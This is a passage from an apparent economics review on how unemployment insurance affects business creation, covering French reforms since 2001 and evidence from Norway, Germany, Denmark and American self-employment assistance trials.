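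The placebo test makes it less likely that industries with more unemployed founders always grow faster. It can't separate the effect of the insurance from that of other help unemployed founders received after 2002. In August 2003, a law on "economic initiative" simplified registration, improved access to finance and made it easier for employees to become founders. The government's reply to Estrosi (2004), *Question écrite n° 40064*, attributed the rise in new firms to this law and the publicity around it. Governments tend to credit their own laws, but the statisticians Daniel and Kerjosse, in *Créations et créateurs d'entreprises*, also point to the 2003 law, along with rising unemployment, and do not mention the insurance.

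According to Daniel and Kerjosse, a start-up aid called EDEN also changed, from a repayable advance to a grant in September 2001 and back three years later. From 2005, very small firms could extend their ACCRE exemption by up to two years. Anyone who received EDEN also qualified for ACCRE, so differences between founders who claimed ACCRE and those who didn't could also reflect these changes.

The 2003 law can't explain the whole gap between exposed and less exposed industries, because the gap had opened by the first half of 2002. It may explain some of the later widening, since simpler registration probably matters most to very small firms. Hombert and colleagues end their sample in 2005, citing later reforms in 2006 and 2008 as a reason, so their estimate includes more than two years in which the 2003 law was in force. Ending the comparison in July 2003 would be a useful check, although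 it would leave less than a year of data after the information campaign.

The reform might have worked by helping founders raise money rather than by insuring them, since a founder could have used the promise of future benefits to get a bank loan. But Hombert and colleagues found that new firms in the exposed industries did not take on more bank debt after the reform. They also cite anecdotal evidence that French banks avoid lending to unemployed people.

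This is good evidence against extra borrowing, but it does not rule out a liquidity constraint. The top-up could begin while the business was still open, so it gave founders money to live on during the first lean months, which may have mattered more than a loan. Daniel and Kerjosse report that 35 percent of founders spent less than €4,000 on setting up. These founders probably lost more than that by going months without an income. The French evidence therefore supports the combination of insurance and money for living expenses better than it supports insurance alone.

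The same agreement also changed the benefit itself, which until 2001 fell the longer a person was unemployed. Fontaine, Rathelot and Roulet (2026), in *Mesurer l'efficacité de l'assurance chômage*, list the end of this decline among the 2001 changes, followed by a cut in the maximum duration from 30 to 23 months in 2002. A benefit that no longer falls makes it easier to stay unemployed, which should discourage people from starting a business. It also raises the floor for those who do start one, because the top-up depends on the benefit. Comparing industries can't separate these two effects, because the exposure measure reflects anything that changes how many unemployed people start firms. The 12 to 14 points are best read as the effect of the whole agreement on founders, possibly including some effect of the 2003 law.

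Some of the new founders could also have been disguised employees, hired back by their old employer as contractors while the state paid part of their income. Hombert and colleagues found that slightly more founders worked with a former employer after the reform, but the increase was no larger in the exposed industries. In the HEC Stories interview *Does Unemployment Insurance Stimulate Entrepreneurship?*, Hombert cautions that the data predate platforms such as Uber, whose drivers he regards as basically employees. The same reform might produce more disguised employment today.

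Hombert and colleagues suggest that a similar reform may add fewer firms in countries where starting one is already easier. In 2004 France had 2.8 new corporations per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 9.8 in the United Kingdom. French benefits were only slightly more generous than the average for rich countries, so unusual generosity probably doesn't explain the size of the French response.

### Crowding out and job creation

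Hombert and colleagues estimate that the reform led new firms to create 9,000 to 24,000 jobs a year in the most exposed industries. The range is wide because the tax records do not show whether founders are on their own payroll. The lower figure is based on the assumption that the records already include every founder, and the higher one adds a job for each. These jobs are not all additional, because new firms take customers and workers from existing ones.

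Employment growth at existing firms with five or fewer employees fell by 2.2 percentage points a year in the most exposed industries compared with the least exposed, according to the detailed results (the paper's introduction gives 2.6). That comes to about 8,000 jobs a year, some of which may have been planned hires that never happened. The reform had no measurable effect on larger firms.

Hombert and colleagues conclude that existing firms lost almost one job for every job that new firms created. That fits the lower estimate, which leaves a net gain of about 1,000 jobs a year. With the higher estimate, existing firms lost only one job for every three that new firms created, and the net gain is about 16,000. In a direct test, total employment in new and small firms grew about 2 points faster in the most exposed industries. That difference is not statistically significant, so it remains unclear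 whether the reform created a useful number of jobs or practically none.

Counting the jobs at new firms would therefore greatly overstate such a reform's effect on total employment. The reform may mostly have changed who works where. Some unemployed people became business owners, while small firms in the same trades hired less or let people go. This can still be a success for a government that wants more people to run their own businesses, but some of the losses fall on other small businesses and their workers.

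Crowding out also suggests that the new businesses offered something people wanted, because otherwise they would not have taken customers from competitors. The experimentation view predicts the strong entry, small loss of quality and shrinking competitors seen in France, although the uncertainty about hiring makes the finding on quality less secure than the other two. According to the 2014 draft, the model's prediction of crowding out assumes few spare workers, which is debatable for a country with 8.3 percent unemployment. Competition for customers is probably the better explanation for the French case.

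The economy can gain from such a reshuffle if workers move to more productive firms. Value added per worker (sales minus purchased inputs) was about €7,000 a year higher in new firms than in small existing firms that were losing staff, and wages were about €5,200 higher. The gap did not shrink after the reform. However, this comparison overstates the new firms' advantage, because it includes only new firms that had survived for two years and old firms selected because they were shrinking. The tax records also cover only about 55 percent of new firms and leave out many of the smallest, the kind unemployed people often start.

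The 2014 draft uses the €7,000 figure for a rough calculation of costs and benefits. If 10,000 jobs a year move to firms that are more productive by that amount, and the firms last five years, the gain is €350 million a year. The insurance fund pays about €140 million a year in top-ups and saves about €45 million because the founders added by the reform stop drawing full benefits. The top-ups cost only about €2,000 a year per founder because some 70 percent of founders earn more than their benefit, but that estimate rests on 38 people in a labour force survey. Most of the money goes to people who would have started a business anyway, since the reform adds only about 12,000 of the 70,000 unemployed founders a year. If the productivity gap were €2,000, the gain would only just cover the fund's net cost.

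## Later French rules on benefits for founders and people who resign

France has kept the 2001 rule that lets unemployed founders draw benefits, but it has changed the terms several times. Since 2006 founders have been able to take part of their benefits as a lump sum. Since November 2019 some employees have been able to resign and claim benefits while they start a business or retrain. A cap on the benefits founders can draw while their business is open took effect in April 2025. Researchers have evaluated few of these changes, so most of the evidence describes who uses the schemes and can't show what those people would have done without them.

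### Monthly payments or a lump sum

An unemployed person who starts a business can keep drawing the monthly benefit, which shrinks as the business earns more, or take a lump sum called the ARCE. According to Unédic's *Aide à la reprise ou à la création d'entreprise (ARCE)* (2025), the lump sum is 60 percent of the benefits the person has left when the business starts. The rate is 45 percent for people whose job ended before July 2023. France Travail, the public employment service, pays half at the start and half six months later if the business is still running.

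Unédic gives the example of someone entitled to €40 a day for up to 548 days who starts a business after drawing the benefit for 30 days. The remaining 518 days are worth €20,720. Sixty percent of that is €12,432, and after a 3 percent deduction for supplementary pensions the founder receives €12,059, in two payments of €6,029.50. If the business closes, the founder can claim the other 40 percent, about €8,300. A founder who has received both payments must wait until about five months after the second to claim it.

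Under the monthly option, the agency takes 70 percent of the founder's business income, divides it by the daily benefit and withholds that many days of benefit. If the business in Unédic's example earns €800 a month, the agency withholds 14 days and pays the other 16, worth €640, which brings the founder's total income to €1,440. The monthly payments stop once the business earns more than about €1,710 a month. The lump sum does not depend on what the business earns.

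The monthly payments therefore protect founders if the business earns little, while the lump sum mainly provides start-up cash. The lump sum is better for founders who expect customers straight away or need to buy equipment, but those who may wait a year for customers do better with monthly payments. Unédic's *Allocataires entrepreneurs* (2023) describes the lump sum as a way to provide capital quickly, and reports that it averaged €11,000 in 2021.

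Most founders choose the monthly payments. Among people who began a claim in 2021, about 230,000 started or took over a business while keeping the monthly benefit, and about 50,000 asked for the lump sum, according to Unédic's *Impact de la convention d'assurance chômage du 15 novembre 2024* (2025). This might mean that more founders need insurance than need cash, although some of the 230,000 were only running a side business while they looked for a job, and the lump sum was less generous then.

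Founders with the best prospects have the most reason to take the lump sum, so we would expect them to do better even if it didn't help them. Unédic (2022) found that they often had more mature projects than founders on monthly benefits, considered their businesses durable and often earned enough to live on. By contrast, in Unédic's 2023 survey, 26 percent of claimants with self-employed work had earned nothing from it in the previous three months and had a legal form that can't pay dividends. France Travail surveyed jobseekers who had registered in late 2014 with plans to start a business. A year later, those who had started one were working long hours, often for little income, but were very positive about the experience.

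None of this shows which option helps more businesses survive. A better test would compare people whose jobs ended just before July 2023 with those whose jobs ended just after, because the second group could get a lump sum one-third larger.

### The cap of April 2025

For people whose job ends on or after 1 April 2025, monthly payments stop once a founder has used 60 percent of the benefits that remained when the business started. The founder can draw the other 40 percent after closing the business. A founder who has declared no business income can instead ask a joint regional committee to release the money. The cap doesn't apply to a business the person ran before losing the job. In Unédic's example, a founder who has 518 days of benefits left and earns nothing can use 60 percent of them, or about 311 days, so payments stop after about ten months instead of seventeen.

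Unédic lists the cap among measures against windfall effects (*effets d'aubaine*), which are payments to people who would have done the same thing without them. Unédic's *Chefs d'entreprise et Assurance chômage* (2024) had already mentioned the aim of limiting these effects. Several of Unédic's figures are consistent with windfall effects. Self-employed claimants whose claims ended in 2022 had used 85 percent of their benefits, compared with 65 percent for other claimants. They were also about twice as likely to have left their job by mutual agreement with the employer, which suggests that some had planned the business beforehand. Of these self-employed claimants, 43 percent had a company that can pay dividends, so they could leave profits in it while drawing full benefits.

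The windfall is probably real, since Hombert and colleagues estimate that most of the top-ups after the 2001 reform went to people who would have started a business anyway. But the 85 percent figure is poor evidence of a windfall, because founders whose businesses earn little also use up their benefits quickly, and the top-up is meant to help them.

The cap also affects founders whose businesses start slowly more than those who earn enough not to need benefits. A founder who earns €1,800 a month draws no benefits and never reaches the cap. One who earns €800 a month reaches it after about 19 months, instead of drawing benefits for 32. This founder can't apply to the committee, because they have declared some income, and has to close the business to get the remaining benefits. The rules therefore still insure founders against failure, but the cap gives them less protection against a slow start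 and may lead some to close businesses that could have grown.

Saving money was another motive. The government had asked for an extra €400 million a year in savings, and Unédic expects the cap to save €840 million a year once fully in force, more than half of the agreement's net savings. About 100,000 people a year will lose a median of €5,000, or 27 percent of their benefits.

Sole traders can avoid part of the cap by registering the business only when the first income arrives, because the days of benefit they draw before then don't count towards it. Unédic's forecast assumes that they will do this, and that those who earn nothing won't start at all. If so, registrations will fall by more than the number of working businesses, and a study that counts registrations would overstate the harm.

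The same agreement withholds the second half of the lump sum from founders who have taken a full-time permanent job. Paying them is a clearer case of windfall, but a much smaller one. About 8 percent of recipients were in this position in 2022, and the change will save about €25 million a year.

### Resigning with benefits

French unemployment insurance normally excludes people who resign, unless they do so for an accepted reason, such as following a partner who moves for work. Someone who resigns to start a business can claim benefits if the business later fails for reasons beyond their control. The right introduced in November 2019 lets founders who resign claim from the start of the project.

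Coquet (2017), in *L'assurance chômage pour les démissionnaires*, argued for such a right before it existed. Coquet thought the insurer should lower the cost to workers of taking a risk, but not bear the risk for them. The benefit would cover daily living costs so that founders could put all their savings into the project. Coquet warned that workers might treat the insurance as a savings account to draw on when they liked, and that some in poor jobs might resign for unrealistic projects and then struggle to find work again. Coquet therefore recommended covering only people with a documented project, while conceding that judging whether a business is viable is a banker's job rather than an insurer's.

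The scheme France adopted follows this advice closely. An employee must have worked continuously for about five years, defined as at least 1,300 days in the previous 60 months. Before resigning, the employee must work out the project with a free careers adviser and submit it to a regional body called Transitions Pro, which decides whether it is "real and serious". After approval, the employee has six months to resign and claim. The benefit has the usual amount and duration, and founders can choose between monthly payments and the lump sum. Within six months of the claim starting, France Travail checks that the person has acted on the project. If they haven't, it stops the benefit and removes them from the register of jobseekers for four months.

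Unédic's *La démission pour projet professionnel* (2024) reports that 17,500 people entered the scheme in 2023 and that it cost €475 million that year. These entrants made up less than 1 percent of the 2.2 million employees who resigned. Coquet had expected about 35,000 entrants a year. Of those who had been in the scheme for at least six months, 66 percent had started a business or were self-employed, while 12 percent had neither done so nor taken any training. Unédic's *Rapport d'allocation et d'impact* (2025) reports 18,000 entrants in 2024 and a cost of €539 million. It also reports that, two years after entering, 68 percent of people who joined between late 2019 and 2022 had started a business and 10 percent had neither started one nor trained.

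Few people seem to use the scheme as a paid break. But the high share who start a business partly reflects the scheme's rules, because people enter with an approved project and must act on it to keep the benefit. Founders who did no training started their business an average of 61 days after their claim began, so most had probably planned it well before resigning. Another 22 percent trained without starting a business, and nursing was the most popular course.

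The users are better off than the average claimant. Unédic reports that at the end of 2024, 59 percent of them had a qualification above the baccalaureate (the school-leaving exam), compared with 37 percent of all claimants, and 31 percent were managers, compared with 12 percent. Their average net benefit was €55 a day, compared with €40. The five-year rule partly explains this because it excludes people who move between short contracts. Graduates probably also find it easier to prepare a file for a committee.

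Nobody seems to have measured how many of these people resigned because of the scheme. The official evaluation, *Rapport du comité d'évaluation de la réforme de l'assurance chômage 2019-2021* (Bjaï, Fauvre and colleagues, 2025), left the scheme out because no research team offered to study it. Some users would have resigned anyway. Others could have persuaded their employer to end the contract by mutual agreement, which gives access to benefits without vetting. The number of entrants is therefore an upper limit on extra resignations among users. Researchers could learn more by comparing employees just above and just below the 1,300-day requirement.

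### Lower benefits with the same right to keep them

The reform that created the right to resign also cut benefits for high earners. Founders could still keep their benefits, so the cut gives some idea of how much the level of the benefit matters on its own. Claimants under 55 (under 57 until April 2025) who earned more than about €4,900 a month before deductions now lose up to 30 percent of their benefit from the seventh month, though the benefit can't fall below about €92 a day. They make up about 3 percent of claimants. Unédic and Dares, the labour ministry's statistics office, used difference-in-differences to compare this group with people whose former pay was just below the threshold.

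Bjaï and colleagues report that people facing the full 30 percent benefit cut found a salaried job about a month and a half sooner, and some did so before their benefit fell. The share with a salaried job within 12 months rose from 34 to 39 percent, according to Unédic's *Principaux enseignements de l'évaluation* (2025). The new jobs were just as likely to be permanent, and base pay was no lower. Waiting longer had apparently gained these people little, although base pay leaves out bonuses, which matter a great deal at this pay level.

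Workers with interrupted careers responded differently to another part of the reform, which lowered their daily benefit by an average of 16 percent but paid it for longer. The share who found work within six months rose from 52 percent to between 56 and 58 percent, but mostly through contracts of less than six months. Some told interviewers that they took short contracts to make up for lost income. One would expect this of people with little money to fall back on, although many of these workers are also in industries that offer few long contracts.

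Unédic's *Évaluation de la dégressivité des allocations les plus élevées* (2025), which combined administrative records with a survey of 15,000 claimants, found that the benefit cut for high earners had no significant average effect on business creation. Starting a business accounts for nearly a third of this group's returns to work. In the survey, 93 percent of founders affected by the cut said it had not influenced their decision, and about two thirds had decided to start a business before they registered as unemployed.

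The average may hide small effects in opposite directions. Seven percent of the founders said that without the cut they would have spent longer looking for a salaried job, so the cut may have pushed a few into business. But the share of people facing the full cut who had a business project when they registered fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, from about 40 percent. Founders left benefits sooner. Eighteen months after losing their job, 10.9 percent of people facing the full cut had started a business and stopped drawing benefits, compared with 8.7 percent without the cut.

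Whether founders keep their benefits can matter more than how large the benefits are, as the earlier example of a business equally likely to earn 120 or 10 shows. When the benefit topped up a failed founder's income to 60, the business was worth as much as a guaranteed 84.9. A 30 percent cut lowers the benefit to 42 and the value of the business to 71, so the person still starts it. If starting the business ends the benefit, the business is worth only 34.6, which is less than the benefit before or after the cut, so the person stays unemployed. The cut makes staying unemployed worse too, whereas losing the benefit makes only starting the business worse.

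The French results fit this account. Letting founders keep their benefits seems to have raised entry in 2001, and later cutting high earners' benefits without removing that right did not measurably lower it. But the two reforms were two decades apart and affected different people. The high earners still had at least €2,760 a month after the cut and probably had more savings than most, so their response is weak evidence of how a carpenter on €1,000 a month would react to losing a third of it.

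### The allowance for failed self-employed people

People who have been self-employed for years usually have no recent job that would entitle them to unemployment benefits. The 2019 reform created a separate allowance for them, the ATI (*allocation des travailleurs indépendants*). According to Unédic, it pays €800 a month for six months. Only about 600 people were receiving it at the end of 2023.

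The conditions are the most likely reason. According to Bjaï and colleagues, the 2019 rules required applicants to have been self-employed for two continuous years in a business that ended in court-ordered liquidation or receivership. The business had to have earned them at least €10,000 a year over the previous two years. Applicants also had to be looking for work and have a current personal income below the RSA, France's minimum-income benefit. A February 2022 law extended the allowance to owners who close permanently, without court proceedings, because their business is certified as not economically viable.

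The two-year rule excludes founders who fail early, and the income rule excludes many owners of the smallest businesses. Owners who see trouble coming and close while the business is still viable also get nothing. An owner who meets every condition gets €4,800 in total, less than a quarter of what the founder in Unédic's ARCE example had left to draw. The official evaluation did not cover the ATI either, but an allowance this small and hard to get is unlikely to persuade many people to start a business or keep one going.

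## Unemployment benefits outside France and the risks people take

French founders have been able to keep their unemployment benefits since 2001, but in many countries an unemployed person who opens a business loses them. Research from Norway and Germany suggests that losing benefits affects when people start businesses and how well those businesses do. Denmark has long let business owners join the same unemployment insurance as employees, and two American states ran randomised trials in which claimants could draw benefits while setting up a business.

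### Benefits that stop when a business starts

Suppose someone receives a benefit of 60 a month, followed by social assistance of 30 a month when it runs out. They could instead start a risky business, which they value as much as a guaranteed 50 a month. They stay on the benefit while it lasts and start the business when it ends. If the government extends the benefit from 12 to 18 months, they start the business six months later, unless they find a good job first. With a 5 percent chance of finding such a job each month, about a quarter of people in this position will find one during the extra six months and never start the business.

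Longer benefits could also help founders by giving them income while they study a market or learn a skill. Which effect is larger depends on how people use the time.

*Unemployment Insurance and Entrepreneurship* (Røed and Skogstrøm, 2014) used Norwegian administrative registers to study when unemployed people took jobs or started businesses. Both became much more likely when benefits ran out or were withdrawn as a sanction. This fits the example above, but it doesn't show why people had waited. Some may have postponed a business they had already planned, while others may have started one only because they could not find a job.

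On average, moving into business paid better than moving into a job, so many of the Norwegian founders were probably not desperate. But the average includes people who started well before their benefits ran out, who may have had the best ideas. Starting a business was also slightly more common in bad times, when far fewer people found jobs. Norway offered few start-up subsidies, although those it had helped people into paid work. In an earlier working paper, Røed and Skogstrøm found that labour market programmes as a whole helped people find jobs but had no effect on business creation. They suspected that the programmes focused too much on job search.

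Camarero Garcia and Murmann (2024), in *Unemployment benefit duration and startup success*, studied how the length of benefits affects the businesses that unemployed people start. They linked a survey of new German firms to employment records and focused on 1,291 people who had founded a firm alone straight after being unemployed. These founders were 44 years old on average, and 85 percent were men. They could have drawn benefits for about a year but had typically started their firm after just under five months.

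German claimants under 45 could draw benefits for at most 12 months. Older claimants could draw them for longer, up to 32 months from age 57. Reforms in 2006 and 2008 together cut the maximum for older claimants by at least six months. The researchers compared founders aged 45 and over who became unemployed before and after the 2006 reform, using younger founders to account for other changes over the same period. They used this comparison, a form of difference-in-differences, to estimate the effect of each month of entitlement.

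Each extra month of benefit entitlement kept founders unemployed for about two thirds of a month longer and lowered their sales in the second year of business by 7.2 percent. It also raised the share of founders who started a business out of necessity by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 35 percent. The effect on the number of employees was clear only outside manufacturing, and in those sectors the effect on founders' motives was no longer statistically significant.

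The survey counted founders as necessity entrepreneurs if their main reason was to escape unemployment or a lack of suitable jobs. About two thirds gave other reasons, such as pursuing a business idea or wanting to work independently. Fairlie and Fossen's definition would have put all of them in the necessity group. Founders who reported necessity were more likely than the others to start a business just before their benefits expired. This suggests that some of the Norwegian rise also came from people who had no other options.

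Businesses started after a long spell of unemployment may do worse because their founders have lost contacts, skills and access to credit. Or the most capable people may leave unemployment first, leaving weaker founders behind. Camarero Garcia and Murmann favour the first explanation because longer entitlement hardly changed founders' observable characteristics. This is reasonable evidence, but records of education and experience can't show how good a founder's idea is.

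Taken literally, the estimate means that six extra months of entitlement would reduce second-year sales by more than a third. That seems a lot for a change in benefit rules, which is a reason for caution. The estimate comes from a fairly small sample and reflects the responses of founders aged 45 and over. Everyone in the sample had founded a firm, so the study can't show whether longer benefits reduce the number of people who start one.

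The German result is compatible with the French one. Quality did not clearly fall in France, where founders could keep their remaining benefits after starting a business and so had little reason to wait. In the ZEW research institute's article *Longer Potential Unemployment Benefit Duration Decreases Start-Up Success*, Murmann says it would be wrong to conclude that governments should shorten benefits. The researchers instead recommend funding good business ideas early in a spell of unemployment and including the self-employed in unemployment insurance.

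### Insurance for business owners in Denmark

*Entrepreneurial Moral Hazard in Income Insurance* (Ejrnæs and Hochguertel, 2008) describes Denmark's unemployment insurance funds, which employees and business owners can choose to join. Members pay a fee that covers about a third of the cost, and the state pays most of the rest. The benefit is up to 90 percent of previous earnings, with a ceiling of about 135,000 kroner (€18,000) a year in 1996. Funds can't reject applicants, and owners must be members for at least a year before they can claim.

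Owners who expect trouble have more reason to join an insurance fund, so a higher failure rate among insured owners could have nothing to do with effort. Ejrnæs and Hochguertel addressed this problem by using an unrelated benefit of membership, the option to retire early at 60. Only fund members had this option, and until 1992 they had to join by the age of 50. A reform that year moved the deadline to 40, so people between 40 and 50 had to join at once or lose the option. Among men born in 1945, the share with insurance rose by 11.5 percentage points in a year. People who joined to retire early had no particular reason to expect their business to fail, so any extra failures among them can be attributed to the insurance.

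*Is Business Failure Due to Lack of Effort?* (Ejrnaes and Hochguertel, 2013) found that insured business owners were about 2 percentage points more likely than uninsured ones to become unemployed. Moral hazard accounted for only 0.6 points of this difference. The rest arose because people who choose insurance differ from those who don't. The data cover self-employed men from 1980 to 1998, whose raw unemployment rate was about 2 percent, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Mette Ejrnæs får publiceret artikel i Economic Journal* (2013).

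An effect of 0.6 percentage points means that for every 1,000 owners insured, about six more become unemployed. This increase is small in absolute terms, but not relative to a rate of 2 percent. Some of the six may have become unemployed for reasons other than reduced effort. Insurance lets owners close a business with poor prospects instead of running up debts to keep it open. Insured owners also have more reason to register as unemployed, since social assistance for uninsured people depends on their spouse's income. The 0.6 points are therefore probably an upper estimate of the unemployment caused by reduced effort.

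Ejrnæs and Hochguertel (2014), in *Insurance, Entrepreneurial Start-Up, and Performance*, used the same retirement rules to study whether insurance encourages employees to start businesses. They followed Danish men of working age from 1980 to 2009, leaving out those already unemployed, and used three changes to the deadline for joining. Among people who joined because of the retirement rules, insurance raised the yearly chance of becoming self-employed by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. A simple comparison would suggest the opposite, since 0.8 percent of insured employees became self-employed each year, compared with 1.5 percent of uninsured ones.

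This effect is very large, since slightly less than 1 percent of employees became self-employed in an average year, but it applies only to people whom the retirement rules brought into insurance. Ejrnæs and Hochguertel estimate that the insurance system increased the number of start-ups over the three decades by a minimum of nearly 5 percent. The founders it brought in were as likely as other founders to employ people and made similar profits.

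The early retirement option may explain part of the increase. Someone who can retire on a guaranteed income at 60 has less to lose from a business that fails at 55, whether or not they expect to claim unemployment benefits. The effect of unemployment insurance on new founders also depends on how soon it covers them. In the 2008 study, Ejrnæs and Hochguertel report that ASE, one of the two main funds for the self-employed, paid only owners who had run their business for at least three years. Insurance with such a rule does little for founders who fail early. The Danish evidence therefore supports the idea that a guaranteed income encourages people to start businesses, but it can't show how much of the effect comes from unemployment benefits.

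Danish owners who close a business usually wait three weeks before they can draw unemployment benefits, or one week after a bankruptcy, according to Akademikernes A-kasse's *Unemployment benefits after you've been self-employed*.

Sinn's point that private insurance attracts the people most likely to claim also applies to voluntary public schemes. *Identifying Selection in Social Insurance* (Ejrnæs and Hochguertel, 2026) compares people who joined a fund to retire early with people who joined for other reasons. The second group already faced higher risks, as they were about 2 percentage points more likely to be unemployed before joining. After people joined, the gap widened by about another 1.5 points. The researchers attribute this increase to people who joined because they expected to change their behaviour once insured, although some may have foreseen a layoff. Together the two effects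 account for about two thirds of the difference in unemployment between insured and uninsured people.

The sample is mostly employees, so the results may differ for business owners. If a government offered founders optional insurance, charging higher premiums for riskier trades would help cover the differences in risk. Closer monitoring, or making owners bear part of the loss, would better address people who join because they expect to change their behaviour once insured.

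### American trials of self-employment assistance

The United States normally requires people on unemployment benefits to look for a job, which makes it hard to spend their time starting a business. Between 1989 and 1991, Washington and Massachusetts tested programmes that waived this requirement and also offered training and advice. Both states recruited people claiming benefits and randomly assigned them to the programme or to a control group that received ordinary benefits.

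What Works Growth's *How to evaluate business advice* compares the effects about 21 months later, and the last three rows of the table show the results.

| | Washington | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Programme group | 755 people | 263 people |
| Control group | 752 people | 258 people |
| Who could take part | Benefit claimants interested in self-employment | Interested claimants who were likely to use up their benefits |
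| How it paid | Periodic payments, with the remaining benefits as a lump sum | A payment every two weeks, equal to the regular benefit |
| Start of self-employment | 5.9 months sooner | 2.4 months sooner |
| Chance of having a job or business | 14 percent higher | 5 percent higher |
| Total earnings | No significant increase | No significant increase |

In Massachusetts, 47.2 percent of the programme group had been self-employed at some point within about 19 months, compared with 28.6 percent of the control group, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Self-employment as a reemployment option*. Of every 100 people offered the programme, about 19 became self-employed because of it, and about 29 would have done so anyway. Everyone in the study had asked to take part and passed an extensive screening, so the rates would be much lower among all claimants.

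The Massachusetts group did not earn significantly more from self-employment, but they earned an average of $5,364 more from ordinary jobs. They were no more likely to take such jobs, but they stayed in them longer. That gain is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant rise in total earnings, but earnings vary so widely that, in a trial of 521 people, a gain from one source can be statistically significant when the gain in the total is not. The evidence that the programme got people into work sooner is more reliable than the evidence that it raised their income. The programme also shortened their first spell on benefits by about two weeks and saved $718 in benefits per person.

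Benus (1995) reports the final results in *Self-Employment Programs*, based on surveys about 33 months after the start in Washington and 31 months in Massachusetts. Both programmes increased self-employment and people's total time in work, and reduced their time unemployed. Both were also cost-effective for the government. However, relatively few new claimants in either state wanted to try self-employment when offered the chance.

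Washington's trial may have had larger effects for reasons other than paying a lump sum instead of periodic payments. Washington's economy was doing well during the trials, while most of the country, including Massachusetts, was in recession. Massachusetts also accepted only people who were likely to remain unemployed for a long time. A fair test would have randomly assigned people in the same state to one form of payment or the other.

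The trials also do not isolate the effect of the income guarantee, because the programme groups received training, advice and permission to stop looking for a job as well. A later federal trial, Project GATE, offered training and other business services to anyone who wanted to start or expand a business. The Congressional Research Service's *The Self-Employment Assistance (SEA) Program* (2023) reports that people in Minnesota who had recently claimed unemployment benefits became more likely to own a business and to be in work. However, they earned less from jobs and no more from self-employment, and they drew benefits for about three weeks longer. Such services can therefore increase business ownership on their own, so some of the effect in Washington and Massachusetts may have had little to do with the income guarantee.

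### The American programmes today

Congress authorised states to run similar programmes in 1993, mainly on the Massachusetts model, and made the authority permanent in 1998. Participants receive a weekly allowance equal to their normal unemployment benefit, for the same length of time, while they work full-time on starting a business. They must have lost their job permanently and be likely to use up their benefits.

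Few US states have active self-employment assistance programmes. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Self-Employment Assistance* lists Delaware, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New York and Oregon. Black Enterprise's *Unemployment Benefits Could Help You Boss Up* (2026) reports that agencies in Mississippi, New Hampshire, New York, Oregon and Washington confirmed that their programmes were running in August 2026.

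The federal count shows 1,404 participants in 2022, including 1,005 in New York and 390 in Oregon. The number had peaked at 3,572 in 2018 and fallen to 669 in 2021, when the pandemic had changed business prospects and participants generally could not claim the temporary federal benefits. The count seems to miss some people, because it shows no participants in Washington in any year, but the Washington State Employment Security Department's *2011 Self-Employment Assistance Program Legislative Report* (2011) estimates that people in the state's own programme had created 370 businesses. Even so, the programmes reach a tiny share of the unemployed.

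The federal rules help to explain why. States may enrol no more than 5 percent of people on regular benefits, though most enrol far fewer. The requirement that the programme cost no more than ordinary benefits would have is probably a tighter constraint. States must also offer training and advice, but can't pay for them out of unemployment insurance. A 2001 estimate put these services at $200 to $1,200 per participant, with another $300 to $600 for administration. Claimants who join can also lose access to extended benefits, which makes the programme less attractive in a recession.

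Participants are older than other claimants, earned higher wages before and more often come from management and professional jobs. In a survey of New York participants, fewer than a third said their business had operated at any time in the first year. Of those running a business in the first quarter after enrolling, 40 percent were still running one three quarters later. The survey has no control group, so it can't show whether the programme helped. But it suggests that many people spend the allowance period preparing a business that never opens, or opens only after the benefits have run out.

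### Insurance and the choice of the next job

Most people who lose a job look for another one, and for them the risky choice is to hold out for a better offer. Daron Acemoglu and Robert Shimer argued in *Efficient Unemployment Insurance* (1999) that uninsured workers take too little risk, and that some insurance can therefore raise the economy's output.

For example, suppose a worker with the logarithmic utility from the earlier examples can take a safe job that pays 65 or apply for one that pays 140, with an even chance of getting it. Applying produces 70 on average, more than the safe job. But if the worker would have only 20 to live on after a rejection, applying is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 52.9, so they take the safe job. If a benefit would give them 40 to live on instead, applying is worth as much as a guaranteed 74.8, so they apply.

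A benefit can also be too generous. Suppose the better job pays only 100, so applying for it produces 50 on average. With a benefit of 40, the application is worth 63.2 to the worker, who takes the safe job. With a benefit of 60, it is worth 77.5 and the worker applies, even though this lowers average output from 65 to 50.

In Acemoglu and Shimer's model, unemployment benefits also change the jobs that employers offer. When workers are afraid of unemployment, firms can fill vacancies easily by offering low-paid jobs that are easy to get, and they have little reason to invest much in each one. When benefits let workers wait, more firms create productive, well-paid jobs that are harder to get. This raises unemployment but can also raise output.

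If insurance works in this way, people with longer benefits should find better-paid jobs. But they may spend longer out of work, and employers may offer them less because their skills have faded or because a long gap looks bad. Suppose that an extension leads people to hold out for 1 percent more pay, and that each additional month of unemployment lowers the pay they can get by 0.8 percent. They gain 0.6 percent if the extension lengthens their search by half a month, but lose 0.6 percent if it lengthens their search by two months.

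Camarero Garcia and Murmann note that studies disagree about which effect is larger. In Austria, workers with a long enough employment record could claim benefits for 39 weeks instead of 30 if they lost their job after turning 40. Andrea Weber and Arash Nekoei used this cutoff in *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?* (2017). They found that the extra nine weeks lengthened unemployment by only about two days and raised pay in the next job by about 0.5 percent, mainly because people found work at better-paying firms.

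Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender found the opposite in *The Effect of Unemployment Benefits and Nonemployment Durations on Wages* (2016). They used age cutoffs in Germany, where workers in their early forties could claim benefits for several months longer than slightly younger ones. The longer benefits lowered pay in the next job, and each extra month out of work reduced it by about 0.8 percent. The extra time apparently did little to make people more selective. Wage insurance, which pays people who accept a lower wage, avoids this problem because it does not reward them for waiting.

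Ammar Farooq, Adriana Kugler and Umberto Muratori report more favourable results for the United States in *Do Unemployment Insurance Benefits Improve Match Quality?* (2020). They used differences in how far states extended benefits during recent recessions, and found that longer benefits led to better matches between workers and jobs. The gains were larger in groups more likely to be short of cash, which fits Chetty's account of the liquidity constraint.

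The results may conflict because people could already claim benefits for different lengths of time. American benefits normally last about six months and the Austrian ones lasted seven, whereas the German workers already had a year. An extension is more likely to improve the next job if people would otherwise run out of money in the middle of their search. The French cut for high earners fits this pattern, since people with substantial benefits returned to work sooner without accepting lower base pay. But the countries also differ in how wages are set and in the state of the economy at the time, so a few national studies can't establish whether benefit length explains the conflict.

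Pay is also an imperfect measure of risk-taking. The Austrian workers who moved to better-paying firms may have ended up in more secure jobs. That would still be consistent with Acemoglu and Shimer's theory, in which the risk is failing to get the job. Testing this directly would require data on the jobs people applied for but did not get, which ordinary pay records do not contain.

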